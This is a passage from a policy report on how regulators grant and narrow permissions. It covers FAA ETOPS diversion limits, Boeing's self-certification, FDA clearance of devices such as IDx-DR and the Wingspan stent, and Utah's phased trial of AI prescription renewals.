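Shutdown rates have since fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA, which once considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, credits ETOPS with much of the improvement. Manufacturers had a strong incentive to fix every cause of shutdowns, because a better record opened more routes. But engines were improving before 1985, and there is no comparison group of engine makers that worked without ETOPS, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

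### What happens when a fleet exceeds its limit

An airline whose in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate exceeds its threshold must look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA has committed not to revoke an approval "solely because of a high IFSD rate". But if it finds a systemic problem in the airline's maintenance or operations, it can shorten the maximum diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

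The FAA's own example shows why automatic revocation would be unfair to small airlines. In it, one airline has 100 twin-engine aircraft and another has 10, and each aircraft flies ten hours a day. Over a year, the large fleet accumulates 730,000 engine-hours and the small one 73,000. Seven engine shutdowns would give the large airline a rate of just under 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, while a single shutdown would give the small airline a rate of 0.014.

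One shutdown would not take the small airline past its own highest-level threshold of 0.02, but two would. If its true rate were 0.01, it would expect 0.73 shutdowns a year. The chance of two or more would be

1 − *e*^−0.73 × (1 + 0.73) ≈ 0.17

About one in six airlines of this size would therefore exceed the threshold each year by bad luck, even with good engines and maintenance. That many false alarms is acceptable if exceeding the threshold triggers an investigation, but not if it triggers a penalty. The drawback of the FAA's approach is that an airline with a real problem can keep flying long routes while it investigates.

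If the world fleet exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. If the FAA judges their measures inadequate and the aircraft unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to everyone who operates the aircraft. A directive can require a repair, withdraw the ETOPS approval, or shorten the allowed diversion time, as one did for some Boeing 787s in 2018.

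### The Boeing 787's shorter limit

In 2018 Rolls-Royce found that some compressor blades in its Trent 1000 engines could vibrate at high thrust and eventually crack. Airlines had already had several engine failures and found many cracked blades. The discovery was especially serious for ETOPS because when one engine shuts down, the pilots normally increase the thrust of the other, perhaps for hours, and high thrust damages the blades.

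The calculation above assumes that the failures are independent, but in these engines the first failure made the second more likely. An engine that met its shutdown threshold in ordinary flight could still be too dangerous for a long diversion, and the shutdown rate would not show this until an aircraft had to divert.

Acting on the manufacturer's report, the FAA ordered airlines to put a shorter diversion limit into the flight manuals of affected 787s within three days (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2018). It did not wait for public comments, because losing both engines could force an aircraft to land away from an airport. The limit fell from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). About a quarter of all 787s had the affected engines, but only 14 of those aircraft were registered in the United States.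 In January 2019 the FAA also limited ETOPS for 787-8s with other versions of the Trent 1000 (FAA, 2019).

The order is a good example of partial revocation. The aircraft kept flying, but not on routes that could require very long diversions, in which the hazard was greatest. The 140-minute limit should have left most North Atlantic routes available, since the FAA had originally set a 120-minute limit to open routes to Europe. The FAA described the order as an interim measure while the manufacturer developed a repair.

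The FAA estimated that the order would cost $85 per aircraft, for one hour of work on the manual. The estimate leaves out longer routes, extra fuel and cancelled flights, which were presumably the main costs to airlines.

### Approval before an aircraft enters service

Boeing did not want airlines to fly its new twin-engine 777 for two years before they could use it on the longest ocean routes. It asked the FAA to approve 180-minute ETOPS at the same time as the aircraft itself. In 1994 the FAA set special conditions that would substitute for service experience. As it later summarised them in the Federal Register (2003), they had five elements:

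- designing the engines and systems for reliability
- correcting faults that had appeared on earlier aircraft
- testing on the ground and in the air
- demonstrating reliability
- tracking every problem until the company solved it

The tests included 3,000 simulated flights with the engine on the ground and 1,000 flights by a complete aircraft. The FAA approved 180-minute diversions about a week before the first commercial flight in June 1995, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet*. Norris reported in FlightGlobal that European regulators had said they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and would want 50,000 engine-hours of good service before raising the limit to 180 for the version with General Electric engines.

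Tests on this scale cannot show that an engine meets the threshold. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown to show with 95% confidence that the shutdown rate was below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. The early-approval method relies instead on finding the causes of failure and removing them before an aircraft carries passengers. Its success depends on how well engineers inspect the test engines and interpret what they find.

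When the FAA reviewed the original tests of the 777's engines, it concluded that a more thorough inspection of the dismantled engines could have revealed most of the faults that caused early failures in service. Inspectors had noted some of the worn or damaged parts but classed them as minor deviations, and nobody had to investigate how they might get worse. The same conditions later caused shutdowns and diversions. Since 2003 the FAA has required a complete teardown and an analysis of anything abnormal.

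The FAA has since made early approval a standard option. Manufacturers can also combine the two methods by accumulating at least 15,000 engine-hours of service and completing most of the tests. After early approval of a twin-engine aircraft, the manufacturer must track and report problems for the first 250,000 engine-hours, and for longer if the engine shutdown rate is still too high or unstable. Service experience still counts, but under early approval airlines gather it while carrying passengers on long routes.

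The method suits aircraft because most of their failures have physical causes that engineers can find by taking an engine apart. It also draws on decades of experience with similar engines. Slow damage is still hard to catch. The FAA acknowledged that test flights are too limited to show how parts fail at the end of their lives, and the Trent 1000's cracks came from vibration damage that built up over time.

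### Boeing's authority to inspect its own aircraft

The FAA approves an airliner's design with a type certificate. At the end of production, it issues each aircraft an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA can delegate much of this work to a manufacturer through its Organization Designation Authorization programme. At Boeing, employees in a unit meant to be independent of the rest of the company act on the FAA's behalf.

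The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. Boeing could still build and sell both aircraft, but every new MAX or 787 then had to wait for a government inspector to certify it.

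The FAA returned this authority gradually too. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of the aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue all the certificates from 20 July (FAA, 2026). It based the decision on eight months of data in which Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors had made comparable findings.

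Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors directly with its own. If Boeing's inspectors had been missing defects or letting them through, their weeks should have produced fewer findings than the FAA's. This is better evidence than a promise of improvement or a description of a new procedure, but it has two weaknesses. Boeing's inspectors knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the results, so they may have taken more care than they will now. And if both groups miss the same kind of defect, the comparison will not reveal it.

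An accident in January 2024 illustrates the second weakness. A panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight because workers at Boeing had not replaced four bolts. The FAA, not Boeing, was issuing the airworthiness certificates for MAX aircraft when that one left the factory, but a final inspection could not easily reveal missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall. The FAA argued that returning this task to Boeing would let FAA inspectors spend more time watching earlier stages of production, where such mistakes are visible, and the accident supports that argument.

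### The production cap

After the panel blew off, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. By summer 2026 it had gradually raised the cap to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Associated Press).

Unlike the cap on Cruise's fleet, a production limit can also improve quality, because a factory under less pressure to speed up has more time to finish jobs in the right order. The cap also gave the FAA something to offer Boeing in return for better work. For more than a year it had little direct effect on output, since Boeing was building fewer than 38 planes a month anyway. It mainly kept output from recovering rapidly before the FAA was satisfied with the factory.

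In late 2026, the FAA still controlled Boeing's next production increase. Boeing had a new 737 production line almost ready in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 23 November that Boeing had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line and speed up production.

The FAA has also kept close control of design approvals. When it certified the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stressed that it had done or directly reviewed significant parts of the work on flight controls, crew alerts and safety assessments. It certified the largest, the MAX 10, in October. Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, including aircraft already flying. Under a 2022 law, airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification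 to fit their existing MAX aircraft with an extra check on the angle-of-attack sensors and a way to silence false stall warnings.

### Who supplies the evidence

| | Type rating for a new variant | ETOPS | Delegated airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the FAA measures | How differently the variant flies and works | Engine shutdowns, and how well other systems would survive a diversion | Whether Boeing's inspectors reach findings comparable to its own |
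| Who supplies the data | The manufacturer describes the design; FAA pilots test it | Manufacturers and airlines | Boeing and the FAA |
| How the FAA can tighten the permission | Require more training or a new rating | Shorten the diversion time | Take back some models or some weeks |

All three depend on information from the companies that benefit from the permission, but the FAA can check some of it much more easily than the rest. An engine shutdown is hard to hide because the crew, the airline and usually the engine maker all know about it. Airlines must report each shutdown within 96 hours, and manufacturers report the shutdown rate for the whole fleet, normally every month. A false figure from one company would conflict with another's. For airworthiness certificates, the FAA collected its own results alongside Boeing's.

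The decision on MAX training had no such check. FAA pilots flew the aircraft, but a test flight with working sensors would not reveal what MCAS did when one failed, so they relied on Boeing to explain the software. As with Cruise's omission in 2023, the regulator set its conditions without knowing the most important fact. The easiest safeguard would have been to have the FAA's design engineers, who knew that MCAS now worked at low speeds, confirm Boeing's description before their colleagues chose a training level.

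## Medical devices: clearance for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits a company to sell a medical device for a stated purpose, called its intended use. The intended use covers what the device does and for which patients, and sometimes who may operate it and with what equipment. A company that wants to sell the same device for another disease normally has to apply again, as an airline must before it flies routes farther from an airport.

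These limits bind the company more tightly than the doctor. Once a device is legally on sale, a doctor may use it for purposes the FDA never reviewed, which is known as off-label use. If the FDA narrows a device's intended use, the company must change its label and marketing, but doctors can keep using the device as before. This differs from California's DMV removing freeways from a permit, which takes the cars off the freeways.

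### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no application. Most other devices reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, called the predicate |
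| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Safety and effectiveness, under controls that the FDA writes for the new type of device |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III, the riskiest class | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself, usually with clinical trials |

A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and is as safe and effective. It may use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A successful De Novo application creates a new type of device. After that one thorough review, competitors can use the first device as a predicate, which can give them an easier route.

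### How IDx-DR earned its autonomy

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. The software analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), whose first author founded the company that makes the software, describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

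In Feng and colleagues' terms for AI agents, IDx-DR has high autonomy and low agency. It reaches a diagnosis alone, but the only action it can prompt is a referral, and an eye specialist examines the patient before any treatment.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The company stopped changing the software before the trial began. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional images and a scan of the retina's thickness. Expert readers, who did not know the software's results, graded the professional's images. Both the software and the readers produced a result for 819 participants.

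| | Readers found more than mild disease | Readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected it | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The test detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease (87.4%, its sensitivity) and cleared 556 of the 621 people without it (89.5%, its specificity). To get enough cases, the researchers had recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar. After correcting for this, they put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, above their preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target.

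Among the 500 participants whom the researchers recruited without regard to blood sugar, 97 had the disease, or 19.4%. In a clinic with 1,000 similar patients, the corrected figures imply:

- Of 194 patients with the disease, IDx-DR would detect about 169 and miss 25.
- Of 806 patients without it, IDx-DR would refer about 75 unnecessarily.

Most of the missed cases in the trial were milder ones. The software flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case that an earlier one missed. Fewer than half of people with diabetes attend eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so without IDx-DR many patients would not be examined.

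Retinopathy is common and serious crashes are rare, so a trial of 900 patients can provide more evidence about the device than 50,000 miles of driving can about a driverless car. The trial tested directly for the device's main failure 198 times.

Testing the system in real clinics also mattered. In a laboratory study, an almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97%, about ten points higher than in the clinic trial. The laboratory graders judged the same photographs as the software, so they could not find disease the photographs did not show. In the clinic trial, the reference standard came from better images, and novices took the photographs for the software. A regulator that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, when the true share was closer to 13%.

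### What the authorisation covers

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, sets limits that follow the trial closely:

- **Patients:** adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial included nobody under 22.
- **Camera:** the Topcon NW400 only.
- **Setting:** primary care clinics, with a doctor's order.
- **Disease:** diabetic retinopathy only. The software does not screen for glaucoma or other eye diseases.
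- **No result:** staff must retest the patient at once or refer them to a specialist.

The last limit matters because a patient may have the disease even if the test fails. The software could not get good enough images from 33 participants whom the readers had graded, and 10 of them had the disease.

The camera limit is narrow, but another camera might produce different colours or detail, and the trial provides no evidence of how well the software would analyse those images. Software can also make such limits easier to enforce. IDx-DR's images go to the company's server for analysis, so the company could refuse those from an unapproved camera. A stent's maker has no such control once a hospital has bought the stent.

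### Approving future changes in advance

Software changes more often than most devices, and every important change could require a new application. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it required a protocol stating how large a change would need one. The company later returned to the FDA several times. According to Innolitics, it supported a 2021 clearance with a new usability study of an updated interface, but relied on the 2018 trial for evidence of accuracy. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists another version in 2022 for the same patients and camera.

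Congress created another option in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. A company submits the plan with its application. If the FDA approves it, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for AI devices:

- a description of the planned changes
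- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their effects

For example, a plan for retinal software might let the company add a second camera if the software reached a stated sensitivity on new images from that camera. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

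*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code adds two safeguards. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot win approval for an unsafe or ineffective device by promising to improve it. (The FAA is more flexible, since it can approve 120-minute flights for an engine that still needs specified repairs.) Second, only the version that the FDA reviewed can serve as a predicate, so a competitor cannot claim equivalence to a version that the company changed later under its plan.

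California lets robotaxi companies replace their driving software without a new application and without any plan of this kind. The FDA's method is a better compromise between speed and control, because the company must commit to a test before it knows the result. But the FDA does not see each result before the new version reaches patients, so the test has to be hard to pass by luck. Suppose that a useless update has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tries ten such updates, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

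1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A sound plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or demand stronger results after each failure.

### Where decision support ends and a device begins

Some medical software needs no permission at all. Since 2016 the law has excluded certain clinical decision support from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

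- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

IDx-DR is clearly a device, because it analyses images and replaces the clinician's reading of them. For other software, the fourth condition in effect makes regulation depend on autonomy. A program that suggests a drug and explains why can be excluded from regulation if a doctor can check the reasoning, but a program that acts without a doctor, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, cannot be excluded.

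The FDA slightly relaxed its policy on 6 January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, even if it met the other conditions. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will now not enforce device rules against some software that gives a health professional one diagnosis or treatment, where only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally deregulate.

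The old rule was awkward because it could lead developers to add worse options to a list just to avoid regulation. But the exclusion depends on doctors checking what the software recommends. People tend to accept a computer's suggestions (automation bias), and a busy doctor who sees only one has no alternative on the screen to compare it with. The FDA can confirm that the software displays its reasons but cannot easily tell whether anyone reads them.

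In August 2026 the FDA announced a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), proposing to make autonomy an explicit part of how it judges risk. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) describes a framework with two axes, a device's autonomy and its clinical significance. The autonomy axis runs from providing information to acting alone, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Devices that patients use themselves might need tighter controls, because patients are less able to spot an error.

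The FDA is also considering a "competency-based approach", which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to the way doctors are evaluated. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. The ten-point gap between IDx-DR's laboratory and clinic results is a good reason to keep the second stage. Companies might also have to monitor the general-purpose model underlying a device, since a change in that model could undermine the earlier evidence, as it could for AI agents.

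None of this is binding. Lenz stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA's paper, which asks 26 questions, some about AI agents, is not even draft guidance. MedTech Dive reported that no device then on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA has no record of such devices to learn from. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported using both axes but wanted the FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

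### Narrowing a permission: the Wingspan stent

The Wingspan stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the brain. The FDA approved it in 2005 under a humanitarian exemption for rare conditions, which requires a company to show safety and probable benefit but not to prove effectiveness. The approval covered patients who kept having strokes despite drug treatment and whose artery had narrowed by at least 50%.

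A randomised trial, SAMMPRIS, then compared stenting plus intensive medical treatment with medical treatment alone. It enrolled 451 patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning attack. Within 30 days, 14.7% of the stent group had had a stroke or died, against 5.8% of the others. That is about one extra stroke or death for every 11 patients who received a stent. The researchers stopped enrolling patients early.

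Consumer advocates urged the FDA to take Wingspan off the market. In August 2012 it narrowed the approved use instead, as FDAnews' *Wingspan Stent to Remain on Market, But With Stricter Indications for Use* (2012) reported. The Hospitalist lists the new terms. A patient must be between 22 and 80 and must:

- have had at least two strokes despite aggressive medical treatment
- have had the latest stroke more than seven days earlier
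- have an artery that has narrowed by 70% to 99%
- have recovered well from the earlier strokes

FDA's *Narrowed Indications for Use for the Stryker Wingspan Stent System* explains that patients with this condition have few treatment options, which was the best reason for leaving the stent on sale. SAMMPRIS had mostly enrolled people with less history of failed treatment, so it was strong evidence against using the stent early but weaker evidence about patients who had run out of alternatives. The decision's weakness was that the FDA also had little evidence that the stent helped those patients.

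The FDA therefore required a follow-up study, called WEAVE. Of the 152 patients who met the new terms, 2.6% had a stroke or died within 72 hours. Doctors in the study also treated 46 patients who did not meet the terms, and about 24% of them had a stroke or died in the same period. The FDA reported these results in 2019, when it reminded doctors that the approval covered only a specific group of patients.

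The comparison supports the FDA's restriction on the stent's use, although the 46 patients may have been sicker in other ways. It cannot show that the stent helps the approved group, because WEAVE had no patients on medical treatment alone. It also shows the limit of this kind of sanction, because almost a quarter of the patients fell outside the approved use even in a study the FDA had ordered.

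### Banning one use: the Rotenberg case

The FDA needed a stronger power to stop doctors from using a device in a particular way. It tried to use such a power against the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, which treats people with severe mental disabilities. The centre gave some residents electric shocks through the skin to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others. Some had blinded themselves or injured their brains by banging their heads.

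FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020) prohibited the use of shock devices to treat these behaviours. The agency had found risks of burns, panic and post-traumatic stress, and only weak evidence of lasting benefit. It left similar devices available for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking. A smoker can usually switch the device off and tell a doctor about any harm, whereas the centre's residents often could do neither.

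A federal appeals court struck the ban down by two votes to one, in D.C. Circuit's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). The majority reasoned as follows:

1. One law let the FDA ban a device that posed an unreasonable and substantial risk.
2. Another forbade it to interfere with a doctor's authority to use any "legally marketed device" for any condition.
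3. Shock devices were still legal for smoking, so they were still legally marketed.
4. A ban on one use therefore interfered with doctors' authority.

Nobody disputed that the FDA could have banned the devices for every purpose. The majority held that this power did not let the agency ban them for only some purposes, because Congress had specifically protected doctors' choice among legal devices.

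Chief Judge Srinivasan argued in dissent that a device could be legally marketed for one use and not for another, since the FDA already regulated devices that way. For example, a machine that stimulates the brain with electricity is in Class II as a treatment for insomnia or anxiety, but in Class III for depression. He saw no reason for Congress to make the FDA choose between banning a useful treatment and allowing a dangerous one.

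Srinivasan's reading makes better policy, and Congress adopted it in December 2022. The FDA can now ban a device "for one or more intended uses", and a device is not legally marketed for a use the FDA has banned. FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law* (2022) objected that Congress was letting the FDA regulate the practice of medicine, and that the change had received little scrutiny. The blog belongs to a law firm that had represented the centre.

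The objection has some force here, because Massachusetts already supervised the treatment closely. Several practitioners had to certify that nothing else had worked, two kinds of committee had to agree, and a judge had to authorise the treatment for each patient. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Medical Device Ban Overturned For the First Time* (2021) reports that a state court had also found the device effective in 2018 for patients whom other treatments had not helped. But a doctor's discretion protects patients best when they can report harm and refuse to continue, and many of these patients could not.

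The FDA has been slow to use its new power. It proposed a second ban in March 2024, according to the Administration for Community Living's *FDA Proposes New Ban of Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024). RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* reported the agency's estimate that about 50 people had treatment plans that included the devices. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) said the FDA planned to issue the final rule in May 2026, but the month ended without one, ten years after the first proposal.

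A regulator therefore needs explicit power to withdraw permission in part, and that power has to cover the conduct that causes the harm. The FDA's authority over Wingspan's label did not let it stop surgeons from using the stent off-label, and its authority to ban the shock devices outright did not let it ban them for only one use. California's DMV had a similar gap in its powers until 2026. The DMV can also use its new power more quickly than the FDA can ban a device, because it does not have to write a regulation first.

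### Off-label use and clinical discretion

Off-label use can expose patients to a device that nobody has tested for their condition. Companies may not promote such uses, but they can profit from them. Under the FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), a company's knowledge that doctors use its device off-label is not enough by itself to show that it intends that use. This protects a company that only learns how its customers use the device, but it also lets sales grow well beyond the approved use without a new application, as long as the FDA finds no other evidence of intent.

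The case for allowing use beyond the stated one is that patients may need it, and evidence for it may emerge, before anyone applies for authorisation. Children and people with rare diseases seldom take part in the trials that companies run. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomised trial, used IDx-DR in young people, although the FDA had authorised it only for adults. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The trial measured attendance more than accuracy, but evidence like this could justify widening the permission. A strict rule against use in children might have made it harder to collect.

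A doctor's discretion is a weaker safeguard for an autonomous device than for a stent. A surgeon who uses a stent off-label understands the artery and can judge the risk. A primary care doctor uses IDx-DR because reading retinas is outside their expertise, so they may not notice if the software performs badly on a new kind of patient. Devices that replace a doctor's judgement should have firmer limits on which patients and equipment they can be used with, with exceptions for supervised research.

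### Drift through successive clearances

The 510(k) route has a different weakness. Each device needs only to match its predicate, which may itself have matched an earlier one, so small differences can add up. If the first device detects 87% of cases and each new one is two percentage points worse than its predicate, the fifth successor would detect only 77%. A trial the size of IDx-DR's could easily miss each two-point drop, because with 198 cases the margin of error is about five points either way.

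In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced chains of predicates and found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied originated from devices without AI. A predicate without AI has no record of how a learned model fails on unfamiliar patients.

The usual defence is that equivalence is only part of the review, since the FDA can also demand performance data, as it did for retinal software. The special controls it wrote for IDx-DR's type of device apply to every later device of that type, and they require clinical data on sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions. They also forbid companies to treat several images from one patient as independent without good reason. The FDA clearance for EyeArt, a rival system, has its own list of permitted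 cameras rather than IDx-DR's.

These controls make drift easier to see, but they set no minimum sensitivity. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the first device in the chain instead of the latest, would prevent a slow decline. But a fixed minimum could keep out a slightly less accurate device that works with a much cheaper camera and reaches more patients.

### Clinical testing and recalls

Many AI devices have had far less testing than IDx-DR. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 FDA authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%, and randomised trials for only 22. Companies may have submitted unpublished data to the FDA, and software that measures the size of an organ has little need for a randomised trial. But doctors cannot use unpublished data to judge a device's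 approved use, let alone an off-label one.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues examined recalls among 950 authorised AI devices. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls. A recall often means a software correction, as it did for Waymo, so these figures do not mean that 60 devices left the market.

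A recall rate of about 6% could mean that most of the devices work well, or that few hospitals check them closely enough to notice errors. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, or more hospitals may use them and report faults.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which means many faults appeared soon after the devices entered ordinary use. This is a reason to require frequent reports in the first year and fewer later. In California, by contrast, makers of driverless cars report less often once the cars are in regular service.

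## Utah's trial of an AI system that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. A patient who needs a renewal answers the chatbot's questions, and if the software finds no problem, it authorises the renewal. Utah planned to reduce doctors' supervision of the system in three phases. In August 2026 the trial was still in the first phase, when a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

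### A waiver instead of a licence

Utah allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions without giving it a medical licence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed a 12-month contract in October 2025, published as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). While Doctronic keeps to the terms, the Division will not act against it for unlicensed practice. The Division also will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised.

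An injured patient can still sue, and federal law still applies. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but the FDA regulates software that makes medical decisions without a doctor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the company would not say whether it had sought the FDA's permission, and the FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots.

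The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

A patient goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity, which Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports involves selfies and photo ID.
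2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
3. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records.
4. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The software authorises the renewal, marked as AI-generated, or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

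The software must hand the case over to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but doesn't state them.

Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not blood tests or hospital stays, so the software depends on patients to report most changes in their health. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the software cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can.

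### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Several news reports, including one by Fortune (2026), gave the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, which would total 2,250 renewals across the nine classes on the drug list. The agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figure.

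The agreement names several performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks and names no one to approve the move to the next phase. Read literally, the agreement starts phase two with patient 251. The Utah Department of Commerce's later *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) is stricter and says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two.

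The AI office can enforce this because it can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. It can also order new safeguards, so it can remove a drug or keep doctors in place without stopping the trial. But the trial has no pass mark, so neither Doctronic nor the public can tell what result would be good enough.

### What 250 clean renewals would prove

Suppose that each of the first 250 patients renews one prescription and the doctors find no errors. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

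3 ÷ 250 = 0.012, or 1.2%

Doctronic told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At an error rate of 1.2%, 20,000 renewals would include 240 errors. If phase two also produced no errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 1,250 renewals would be 0.24%, or 48 errors in 20,000. Many of these errors might be harmless, such as renewing an allergy tablet that the patient no longer needs.

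The bound on the error rate is much looser for the riskiest drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that includes blood thinners. If patients requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 renewals would be for one of those five. Even if the AI handled all of them correctly, its true error rate for that class could be more than a third.

A better first phase would count each drug class separately and require more cases for the dangerous ones. Reviewing 3,000 blood thinner renewals would take a doctor 250 hours at five minutes each. If the doctor found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.1%. Doctronic reports in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that it has raised $65 million, so the review would be a modest cost for the company.

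### The first five months

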